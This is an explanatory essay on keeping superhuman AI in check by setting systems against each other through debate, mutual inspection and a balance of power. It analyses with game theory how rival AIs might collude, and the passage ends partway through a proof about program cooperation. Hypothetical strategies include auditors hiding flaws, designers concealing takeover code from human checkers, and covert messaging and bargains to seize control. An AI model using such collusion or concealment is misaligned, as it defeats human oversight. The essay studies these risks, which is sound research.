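# Could AI systems far more capable than people be kept in check by setting them against each other?

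## What does it mean to set AI systems against each other, and what must hold for it to work?

Setting AI systems against each other is a way to supervise systems more capable than the people responsible for them. The systems argue opposite sides of a question, inspect each other's work or limit each other's power, and people rely on the rivalry to expose errors and deceptions they could not find alone. The approach is one branch of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot assess unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the best-known form of this rivalry, in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

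Most supervision relies on recognising good work. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still see whether a robot has managed one, and can train the robot by approving the better attempts. This stops working when judging the result is as hard as doing the task. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. If AlphaZero proposes a move, only a player of roughly the same strength can say whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with its best countermove, the first copy can reply, and the two can play on to the end of the game, when any novice who knows the rules can count the score. The novice then has evidence about a move far beyond their understanding. But most questions that people would like to put to a very capable AI system lack Go's exact rules for deciding who won.

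### The child and the chief executive

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, described the problem with an analogy that later writers have used. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire an adult to run it, without seeing résumés or checking references. Some applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

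Every test the child might think of is flawed. If the applicants explain their plans, the child will pick the explanation that sounds best to an eight-year-old. If the child demonstrates how to make decisions and hires whoever copies them most closely, the new chief executive will either have an eight-year-old's judgement or be a schemer pretending to have it. A trial period is no better, because a schemer can behave well until it ends.

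The child in the analogy is a person training an AI model, and the interview is the training. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical score called a reward, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model so that similar attempts would score higher. The cycle repeats millions or billions of times. When people give the score, the reward measures how good the behaviour looked to them. Cotra stresses that this process selects for high scores, however the model gets them. A financial adviser model rewarded when its customers seem to grow rich might learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes. A model trained to design drugs might develop a drive to understand physics and chemistry because that drive helped early in training, and later hide it so that its trainers do not remove it. The finance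 model is a sycophant and the drug model is a schemer, and either could score as well as a saint.

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) suggested that the child could also have the applicants evaluate and criticise each other. If that goes well, the child only needs to verify some basic factual claims to know whom to hire. Karnofsky used the term "AI checks and balances" for the general idea that no single system needs to be safe on its own, provided that the right combination lets human interests win out.

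### Three arrangements

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge does not have to survey everything that bears on Alaska and Bali, because each system has an incentive to attack the weakest point in the other's case. In the original design, both systems may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

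In mutual inspection, one AI system examines what another has done and reports what it finds, without a set question or opposing sides. Karnofsky gives an example from computer security, where an AI system with aims of its own might notice a weakness in some software and keep quiet about it in case it proves useful later. Developers could train other systems purely to find and patch such weaknesses, and could run several at once, so that each must find something the rest have missed to score even moderately well. Developers could similarly reward one system for answers that people rate highly, and another, the auditor, for a compelling argument that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky concedes that audits could train the audited systems to fool auditors, but guesses that it is harder for a system to learn to fool something like a copy of itself than to fool a person.

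A balance of power needs no judge. Rival systems restrain each other because each can resist the others and would lose if another took control. For example, several AI systems of similar strength, run by different companies or states, might each guard its own computers and money against the rest. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes a related claim, that the future is safer if "power is broadly distributed". But that claim concerns which people and institutions hold AI, and it assumes that the systems do what their holders want. A balance among the AI systems themselves would have to work even if the systems did not do what their holders wanted.

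### The two conditions

Setting AI systems against each other can protect people only if the rivalry is real, meaning that the systems gain by checking each other. This condition fails when the systems collude, that is, when they cooperate against the interest of those who set them to check each other. (The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, defines collusion more broadly as "undesired cooperation".) Where there is a judge, the judge must also be able to tell who is right, at least often enough that the systems do better by being honest. A balance of power doesn't need such a judge, but it depends even more on the rivalry being real. It also requires that a standoff among the systems keep people safe, and not only protect the systems from one another.

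In 2022, Karnofsky described two ways this could fail. The systems might coordinate against people. For example, an AI auditor might stay silent about the worst problems it discovers because silence best serves its own unintended aims. Or the argument between the systems could become too hard for people to judge. In the analogy, adult A tells the child that adult B is lying, adult B denies it, and the child has to decide whom to believe. Karnofsky thought the outcome was "genuinely uncertain" and would depend on the details.

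Opinion was already divided on whether AI systems would collude. Cotra reports that optimists expect sycophants to help catch schemers if they are rewarded for pointing out other models' bad behaviour. Pessimists reply that most models will be schemers, which value human approval only as a means to something else. Once such models are collectively stronger than people, the pessimists argue, they will gain more by working together than by informing on each other. The disagreement is mainly about what the systems want, since rewarding a sycophant for informing works only as long as it wants the reward.

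Researchers have had doubts about the judge since debate was first proposed. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They imagine a judge who must decide whether there is a mistake in a proof that is thousands of pages long and in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow their dispute to a single logical step that the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues did not know whether real people are good at such checking. In the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the claim holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than people at persuading and deceiving.

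Seven years later the same assumption was still unproven. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a debate-trained research system is safe to use inside an AI company. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to establish. They argue that the judge's random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but that systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters can learn to exploit, will not. They also assume a system that is not "*extremely* superhuman". This limits the capability gap, meaning how much more able the debaters are than the judge, but the objection to the whole approach concerns a gap with no such limit.

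### Some game theory

Whether AI systems set against each other really compete depends on their incentives, which can be described using game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Buhl and colleagues apply the term to the trained models, so a debate is at equilibrium when neither debater could raise its expected reward by adopting a different general way of debating. Reinforcement learning tends to push models towards equilibrium because it reinforces any change that scores better. The designer must therefore find a game in which the players are honest at equilibrium, and then make sure that training gets close to that equilibrium.

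An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two prisoners separately and each can either stay silent or inform on the other. The numbers below are their scores, with prisoner A's first. Higher scores are better.

| | B keeps silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A informs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

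If B keeps silent, A gets 5 by informing and 3 by keeping silent. If B informs, A gets 1 by informing and 0 by keeping silent. Informing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both inform and get 1 each. If both had kept silent, they would have got 3 each.

If the prisoners are two AI systems that inspect each other, the table describes what an overseer hopes for. The overseer wants the systems to inform on each other. But each system would get two points more if both kept silent than if both informed, so they have a reason to look for a way to keep silent together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects that superintelligences would find one.

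In a constant-sum game, the players can't both gain by cooperating, because whatever one gains the other loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the scores add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on what the players do, so they have something to bargain over. In a debate with one winner, if one system wins with probability *p*, the other wins with probability 1 − *p*, and no agreement between them can raise both figures. Irving and colleagues chose this structure deliberately. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent pair of lies and both be rewarded. However, the constant-sum structure removes the incentive to collude only over the rewards within the game. Irving and colleagues point out that a system able to tamper with the software that runs the debate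 could arrange for both sides to win every time. Two scheming systems may also share an interest in something that the score does not measure.

Competition for a prize does not guarantee the truth either. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a game in which several AI agents all know which of two answers is correct. They announce their answers in turn, each hearing the earlier ones, and then argue before a human who takes evidence at face value, without accounting for the fact that an interested party selected it. The human picks an answer, and the prize goes to a randomly chosen agent among those who gave it. Suppose that the truth is slightly easier to argue for, and that the agents mainly want the prize but also have a weak preference for the human to be wrong.

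With two agents, both tell the truth. If the first lied, the second could give the correct answer, win the argument and take the whole prize, so the first tells the truth and the second does best by agreeing. With three agents, all of them lie. If the first two disagree, the third decides which side wins. It will split the prize with one partner either way, so it follows its slight preference for the wrong answer. The other two foresee this and give the wrong answer from the start. Sornwanee proves that agents tell the truth whenever their number is even and lie whenever it is odd. The pattern reverses if the agents slightly wish the human well but the truth is slightly harder to argue for. The model is small and assumes perfectly calculating players, so it is not a sound basis for choosing the number of debaters, but it does prove that adding a competitor can make the answer worse.

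### How capable the systems are now

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models outperform experts at some tasks, notably in mathematics and programming, and speed up research, including the research that produces their successors. They still fall short of superintelligence, which here means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. AlphaZero outplayed every human at Go but had no ability outside board games. Current models are vastly broader, but their lead does not yet extend to nearly every field. Sornwanee uses "superintelligence" more loosely, for superhuman performance in "several domains", which present systems arguably achieve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, still treats superintelligence as something to come. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that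 it could arrive as soon as 2027.

In the November statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to the capability gap between superintelligence and people, and to loosen those limits only as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what the models do, but did not say where to set it or who would check that companies comply.

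## Would rival superintelligences have reason to side with each other against people?

People who want superintelligences to restrain each other often start from the way societies restrain powerful people. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin, a science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, argues that only one method has ever curbed thieves, kings and feudal lords, which is to divide power among rivals who compete under rules. He points to courts, where lawyers attack each other's cases; markets, where companies compete for customers; and science, where experts look for mistakes in each other's work. He credits these arrangements with most of what modern societies have achieved, though he admits that cheats always threaten them.

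Brin expects AI systems to become too fast for people to follow, so that only other AI systems can catch them lying or cheating. He would have them inform on each other. Regulators would fall behind as the systems improved, but rival systems might keep up because they would be improving too.

Setting AI systems against each other requires them to have separate identities. Copies of one program, or systems that one company controls, have little reason to expose each other. Under Brin's scheme, every system above a certain level of ability would have a registered name and a core program, which he calls a Soul Kernel, in a particular piece of hardware. The system could do most of its work elsewhere. The kernel would serve as identification, and customers and other AI systems would refuse to deal with any system that could not show its kernel.

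The systems also need a reason to inform on each other. Brin suggests rewarding them with memory, processing power or access to physical resources whenever they stop something bad by exposing a rival. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he added that a system that grows large and behaves well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none outgrows the competition. He also agreed with a reader that the contest would need rules and referees.

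Superintelligences might refuse to compete with each other. Brin hopes they would see the benefits of open competition, which has produced more wealth and invention than rule from the top, and which produced them too. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), he suggested that they might also look at an apparently empty universe and conclude that civilisations stagnate when they concentrate power. But he conceded that they may find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. His book *AIlien Minds* (2026) centres on what they will choose. In March, Brin (2026) also passed on a report that AI agents rewarded for winning drift towards manipulation and collusion.

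An exchange on Twitter between Yudkowsky and Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora, exposed a weakness in the comparison with courts. D'Angelo observed that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied, "Lawyers combined cannot casually exterminate nonlawyers." D'Angelo answered that lawyers would not want to, since it would leave them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that building even one superintelligence with such values is the unsolved problem. Human rivals also live in a society that can punish them all, as when a state punishes a cartel of companies, but there might be nobody able to punish a cartel of superintelligences.

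### Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines a world with twenty superintelligences with different goals. He writes in item 34 that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for them to "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that people cannot join the agreement because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot tell what it will do.

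Yudkowsky explained the motive more fully in comments under a post by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that designers can prevent collusion. Yudkowsky replied that if twenty entities far smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it is hubris to think that people can get them to choose betrayal. The entities don't need loyalty to each other or a common purpose, because they can all gain something by cooperating as long as their goals are not exact opposites.

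Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach would require "something like a theorem" to justify it. Yudkowsky offered no proof. He accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would cooperate with humanity, and that another would include one that betrays the rest, though he doubted that the betrayal would help people much. His claim is about the systems that current training methods are likely to produce.

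Drexler also questioned whether the systems need goals of this kind. He treats intelligence as an ability to predict and solve problems, which a system could have to a superhuman degree without having any goal beyond its current task. Such a system would gain nothing from conspiring. His example was language models trained only to predict text. Developers now also train these models to pursue goals over long tasks, which weakens the example, but Yudkowsky's argument applies only to systems with lasting aims of their own.

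Even then, they might not want to harm people. In the exchange with D'Angelo, Yudkowsky gave three reasons they might harm people. People could build more superintelligences that compete for resources, large projects such as boiling the oceans to cool computers could kill people as a side effect, and human bodies contain usable atoms. D'Angelo thought stopping people from building rivals would be easier than exterminating humanity, and he saw no shortage of atoms. But a system that only stopped people from building or switching off AI would still take control from them.

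### When collusion pays

A small calculation shows what the motive to side with each other depends on. Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, inspect each other. A wants to make as many paperclips as possible and B as many staples, so neither cares whether the other succeeds. Each system's outcomes can be scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it controls all available resources and 0 means that it controls none, whether because people have shut it down or because the other system has everything.

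Each system can expose the other and collect a small, certain reward *r*, which it keeps even if the other exposes it too. Or both can keep silent and attempt a joint takeover, which succeeds with probability *q*. If it succeeds, they toss a coin for everything or divide it equally, so each expects a score of ½. If it fails, people shut both of them down. The expected score from collusion is

*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*/2.

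Collusion is the better choice when *q*, the chance that a takeover succeeds, is more than twice *r*, the value of the reward for exposing the other system. If the reward is worth 0.01, the takeover needs more than a 2 per cent chance of success. If the reward is worth 0.2, it needs more than a 40 per cent chance. If the reward is worth ½ or more, collusion is never the better choice.

The size of *r* depends on what the systems want. For a system that always wants more paperclips, any computing power people could offer is worth little compared with half of everything. A system with modest wants might value the same reward at 0.9. Even if half of everything would satisfy it completely, it would not gamble on a takeover with less than a 90 per cent chance of success. Brin's rewards could therefore work on easily satisfied systems, but would fail on the ambitious ones Yudkowsky has in mind.

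Each system also has to consider that the other might inform. If A keeps silent and B exposes it, A gets 0. If A believes B will keep silent with probability *s*, collusion is worth *s* × *q*/2 to A. With a reward of 0.01 and an even chance of a successful takeover, A should keep silent if it thinks B is more than 4 per cent likely to do the same.

When the prize is large enough, each system does best by matching what the other does, whether that is keeping silent or informing, so both outcomes are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each prisoner does better by informing even if the other keeps silent. The overseer has to keep both systems informing, even though both would prefer the outcome where they keep silent.

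Adding more systems can make collusion less attractive. A commenter under Drexler's post pointed out that if people shut down every AI system caught deceiving them, a single informer among twenty would get all the silent ones shut down. Suppose that twenty systems would share equally a prize worth 1, that the reward for informing is 0.01, and that a takeover has an even chance of success if every system keeps silent. If each of the other nineteen independently keeps silent with probability 0.9, all of them do so only about 14 per cent of the time, and collusion is worth about 0.003 to each system, less than the reward for informing. But if the probability is 0.99, collusion is worth about 0.02, twice the reward. The protection also depends on the systems deciding independently, and superintelligences that reason alike might all keep silent for the same reason.

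A and B gain nothing from colluding if their goals are exact opposites. Suppose B wants as few paperclips as possible, so whatever is good for A is equally bad for B. The table shows the scores for unrelated and for opposite goals, with A's score first.

| Who ends up in control | Unrelated goals | Opposite goals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| People, who shut both down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

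If two systems have exactly opposite goals, a joint takeover followed by a coin toss is worth *q* × (½ × 1 + ½ × −1) = 0 to each of them, whatever the probability *q* that the takeover succeeds. Even the smallest reward for exposing the other system is worth more. No other division helps, because any change that makes the deal better for one system makes it worse for the other by the same amount. Yudkowsky accepts that in this case at least one of the systems might have an incentive to inform on the other. But he thinks that giving two systems exactly opposite goals would take far more control over what they want than present training provides.

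### Are rivals for the same resources in a constant-sum game?

One commenter under Drexler's post argued that nobody needs to deliberately give AI systems opposite goals. Almost any two systems with different long-term aims would want all the resources they could get, so each one's gain would be the other's loss. They might ally for a time, but either would overpower the other as soon as it could. The commenter concluded that the universe is "a strictly zero sum game" for them.

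Another commenter, TekhneMakre, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, objected that this leaves out the possibility that neither system wins. In the column for unrelated goals, the scores add up to 1 if either A or B takes control, but to 0 if people shut both down. If the game were constant-sum, A would value that shutdown as much as an even chance of beating B for control of the universe, but a system that wants paperclips would much prefer the even chance.

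TekhneMakre's opponent granted that these scores are not constant-sum, but thought one of the two systems would very likely win in the long run. The opponent proposed counting people as a third player who could also end up in control. On this view, A is just as likely to join people against B as to join B against people.

Counting people as a player does make the total constant, since exactly one of the three wins. But a game can be constant-sum for three players without being constant-sum for any two of them. Suppose each has a one-in-three chance of winning if nobody cooperates. If the two AIs can certainly defeat people together and then toss a coin to decide which of them wins, each AI raises its chance from a third to a half, while people's chance falls to zero. This supports TekhneMakre, since rivalry over the same resources does not remove the reason to collude.

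It also supports part of the opposing view. A and people could also raise their chances to a half by joining against B. The scores don't determine which pair will form, so that has to depend on something else, such as who is strong, who can be trusted and who can make a deal. The opponent may also be right that A and B would fight after a joint victory, but that would come too late for people. TekhneMakre doubts that even this later contest would be constant-sum, because war would destroy resources that both systems could have used.

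### Colonisers and the colonised

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, thinks common sense is enough to predict that people would be left out of deals between superintelligences. Powerful parties who hate each other often cooperate to exploit the weak. He gives the examples of oligarchs who fear one another but together exploit a country's population, and rival empires that coordinate to enslave the people they conquer. He attributes this to the powerful being able to communicate more easily with each other than with the weak. They therefore bargain with each other more often, and each round gives those present a chance to improve their terms.

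Ruthenis illustrates this with a story about a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations, each intent on taking its land. The nations are old enemies, so a clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other by making one a sensible offer of local knowledge and help in trapping the other. But the nations meet each other many times between meetings with the tribe. They use the offer as a bargaining chip in their other quarrels, until both know about it. Then the nation that was to be trapped offers its rival a better deal, perhaps on a trade matter the tribe has never heard of, and the two divide the land between them.

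A critic replied that colonisers had mostly raced and fought each other for territory instead, with local peoples taking one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off as a result. The critic answered that outcomes varied, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of the alliances they chose. Even so, the United States drove most of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s.

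Another writer used the same history to argue that fighting among the strong does not prevent them from cooperating against the weak. European states were almost constantly at war, yet they divided much of the world among themselves. The writer imagines a Native American who proposes to register the tribe as a nation, sign treaties and benefit from the European balance of power, and says this person would have been "disastrously wrong". In 1900, eight rival powers, most of them European, sent a joint force to suppress the Boxer uprising in China.

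The history is therefore evidence against both the claim that rivals always collude and the hope that real rivalry protects bystanders. Local allies had some bargaining power while colonisers needed their soldiers, trade or knowledge of the land. People would at first have similar bargaining power with superintelligences, because they run the power stations and data centres and can make AI systems legal or illegal. They would lose it as machines took over the work. Ruthenis's explanation depends on the strong being free to talk to each other, so it is more convincing for superintelligences that already run companies and armies than for systems that an overseer can keep apart.

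### Systems that side with people

The rivals considered so far are indifferent to people, but some superintelligences might care about them at least in part. The commenter who had argued with TekhneMakre expected such systems to find each other and form a coalition around human interests, where they could most easily agree. For example, one system might want to keep people alive but abolish pleasure, while another might want to keep them alive but increase pleasure. A natural compromise would be to keep people alive and leave their pleasures alone. Systems without this concern for people would form a coalition only out of necessity, and would distrust each other. The commenter compared the two camps to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

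Others in the discussion found the comparison too simple. The Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting against Germany, and democracies today trade with autocracies when it suits them. One participant still imagined the twenty systems killing everyone and dividing the universe. The only difference would be that a person might like a little of what they built. Partial concern for people helps only if it covers what people need. A system could value human art or human happiness and still see no reason to leave people in charge.

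The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several AI powers would nevertheless be safer than one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share them. People might then be safe even though most of the systems do not share their values, just as small states gain influence by joining alliances.

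With twenty systems, the chance of at least one ally is about 88 per cent. That figure holds only if each system turns out well or badly independently of the others. If developers all use similar training methods, the systems might all turn out well or all turn out badly, and the chance of having an ally could fall back towards 10 per cent, the chance with a single system. One or two allies among twenty might also be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" if the systems fight long wars. They call their preference for several powers tentative and accept that gambling on one system could be safer if such conflict is likely enough.

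### A balance of power without a judge

If several superintelligences survive, each might hold back from trying to dominate the world because it would expect the others to oppose it and perhaps destroy it. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* compares this to the Cold War nuclear standoff, in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also expects coalitions to form against any system that threatens to dominate the others.

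Such a balance has to survive its early days, when one system may be far ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. The leading system needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. The next system appears after a delay and then needs time to prepare a defence. A single system ends up in control if

attack time < delay + defence time.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the delay averages 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the chance that one system wins outright is about 0.3 per cent. If the delay is 60, an attack takes 6 and a defence still takes 3, one system is almost certain to win. They argue provisionally that an attack will probably take less time to prepare than a defence, and less than the delay. Either condition alone would let the leading system win. Since they prefer a world with several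 powers, they look for ways to make such a world more likely. Millidge is more hopeful that several will survive, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and physical limits on hardware slow the leader down.

Even a stable balance among AI systems may not protect people the way nuclear deterrence protects a country that can strike back. In one scenario from the discussion of Yudkowsky's list, many AI systems obey human laws because none of them is strong enough to break them. Then one system discovers a technology that can kill all people but cannot destroy the other systems. It uses it, and goes on trading or competing with the others as before. They have no reason to retaliate unless they care about people, need them, or take the attack as a sign that they will be next.

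That last possibility gives people some protection, because a system unsure how its rivals would react may find it safer to leave the existing order alone. If AI systems improve slowly, they may also spend years working under human laws and come to rely on them, so they would lose something by abandoning them. The reply in the same discussion was that superintelligences could simply agree among themselves on new laws that would take effect once people are gone.

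A balance of power among AI systems could also harm people without any attack. Millidge warns that evolutionary competition may erode the systems' values. If spending resources on human welfare slows a system's growth, systems that care about people could lose ground to those that don't, even if no rival attacks them.

### The bargain in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal between rival systems. In one ending, superintelligences from the United States and China help negotiate peace between the two countries, but the treaty is really a settlement between the systems. They create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which later kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

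AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds a system that sides with people. Two systems with aims of their own, Agent-4 and Deep-2, build up weapons and influence but put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent. They then approach Elara-3, which is loyal to people, and threaten war unless it makes a deal. Under the deal, people keep the Earth, Deep-2 gets half of the space beyond it, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which accepts because war would be worse.

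In the earlier calculation, an equal share of a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth only 0.05 to each system. The threat of a takeover gets Agent-4 a quarter of space and Deep-2 half. Systems may therefore gain from preparing a takeover even when the attempt would not be worthwhile, and a superintelligence allied with people may keep them alive without preserving their position.

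These events are invented, so they illustrate a motive but are not evidence of how real systems would act. The two stories are also not independent. The later one takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and its author says the similar ending may reflect a lack of imagination. *AI 2027 Response* finds the original bargain implausible because the two systems are so unequal in power and would have trouble negotiating.

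Two systems of unequal power could still make a deal, but the stronger one would want a larger share. Suppose it has a 60% chance of taking over alone, and the two together have a 90% chance. The stronger system gains from an alliance only if it gets more than two thirds of the prize, since two thirds of 90% is 60%. The weaker one might well accept the rest if it would otherwise get nothing. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) says Yudkowsky similarly expects each system to get at least as much as it could win by fighting. It also notes that a system might lie about the code it runs. In AI Futures Project's later story, the best plan for both Agent-4 and Deep-2 is to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect", so each needs some assurance that the other will not turn on it first.

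## Could rival systems strike and keep a bargain without an enforcer?

Two AI systems that would both gain from colluding still need a reason to trust each other. People who sign a contract can go to court if the other side breaks it. Superintelligences conspiring against people would have no court, and one of them would usually have to do its part before the other did.

Yudkowsky argues that rival systems could strike and keep a bargain without an enforcer. In item 35 of his list, he imagines one superintelligence that designs nanotechnology (molecule-scale machinery) and another that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. The checker verifies this commitment and approves a design that allows the designer to take over.

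The designer does not have to contact the checker or know that it wants paperclips, since half the universe is useful for almost any goal. But it must bind its own future behaviour, because it would have no use for the checker after a takeover. The checker must be able to tell whether the commitment is binding, and approve the design only if it is. If it would approve either way, the designer could keep everything. Yudkowsky accepts that minds of human ability could not do the checker's part. He assumes that each system can reason about what the other's code is likely to be, not that it can see the exact code.

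He also gives a version that needs no such commitment. The designer hides the code for a third superintelligence in its design, and this new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker reads the code, sees what the new system would do and approves the design. For this to work, the designer has to write a superintelligence whose aims are plain to the checker but not to people.

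Game theory describes several ways to cooperate without an outside enforcer, each of which works under different conditions. Most would be easier for systems that can exchange messages, and systems might do so covertly even if their overseers forbid it.

### Repeated play

Rivals that meet repeatedly can punish each other's betrayals without an enforcer. In the prisoner's dilemma, game theorists name the choices from the players' point of view, so keeping silent is "cooperating" and informing is "defecting". An overseer wants the systems to inform on each other, which in these terms means defecting.

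Suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* that the same two players meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let *R* be the score for mutual cooperation, *T* the lone defector's score and *P* the score for mutual defection. A player that always cooperates expects a total of

*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *d*).

A player that defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to

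*T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the prisoner's dilemma scores of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two systems with at least an even chance of meeting again can keep covering for each other if each expects the other to follow the same rule.

This fails if either player has no memory of earlier rounds, because that player cannot treat a traitor differently from a partner, so the other can betray it without being punished later. Against a forgetful player that always cooperates, defecting earns 5 in every round instead of 3, however likely another round is. A language model that starts each inspection afresh has the same weakness unless it can consult a log of its rival's past actions.

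The players also must not know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, the threat of punishment can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Repeated play could keep two systems silent through years of inspections, but a takeover may well be the last round, because a traitor that seizes everything need not fear punishment afterward. Even if play might continue, raising the payoff for betrayal from 5 to 50 raises the threshold to 47/49, or about 0.96.

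*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The models defected throughout when they played only once. Repetition produced some cooperation, but much less when partners varied. Contracts that paid players for cooperating worked better than repetition, and so did letting players hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. But the experiment's software carried out the contracts and ran the mediator, so both arrangements had an enforcer. Conspiring superintelligences would have to build their own enforcer, as the designer does when it hides a third system in its design.

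### Reading each other's code

Players who can read each other's code may be able to cooperate even if they meet only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in 2004. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could score higher by submitting a different one.

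One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each scores 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player that switched scores at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes Tennenholtz's more general theorem, which is that programs can sustain any result the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hurt it. That includes very unequal bargains, so the players still have to settle on one.

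Cooperation that depends on matching code is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if two programs cooperate only when their code is identical, a stray comment in one would make them defect against each other. A staples maximiser and a paperclip maximiser could not use this method, because their code differs from the start.

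In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

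Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it may seem that both would search in vain and defect. They find the proofs because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if the formal system can prove, for some statement, "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

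For the FairBots, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate too. The formal system can therefore prove, from the code of the two programs, that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The reasoning behind the theorem is short. It starts with a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then both programs cooperate."

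1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove that both programs cooperate.
2. The programs find that proof, so they do cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if L is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what L asserts, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, both programs cooperate.

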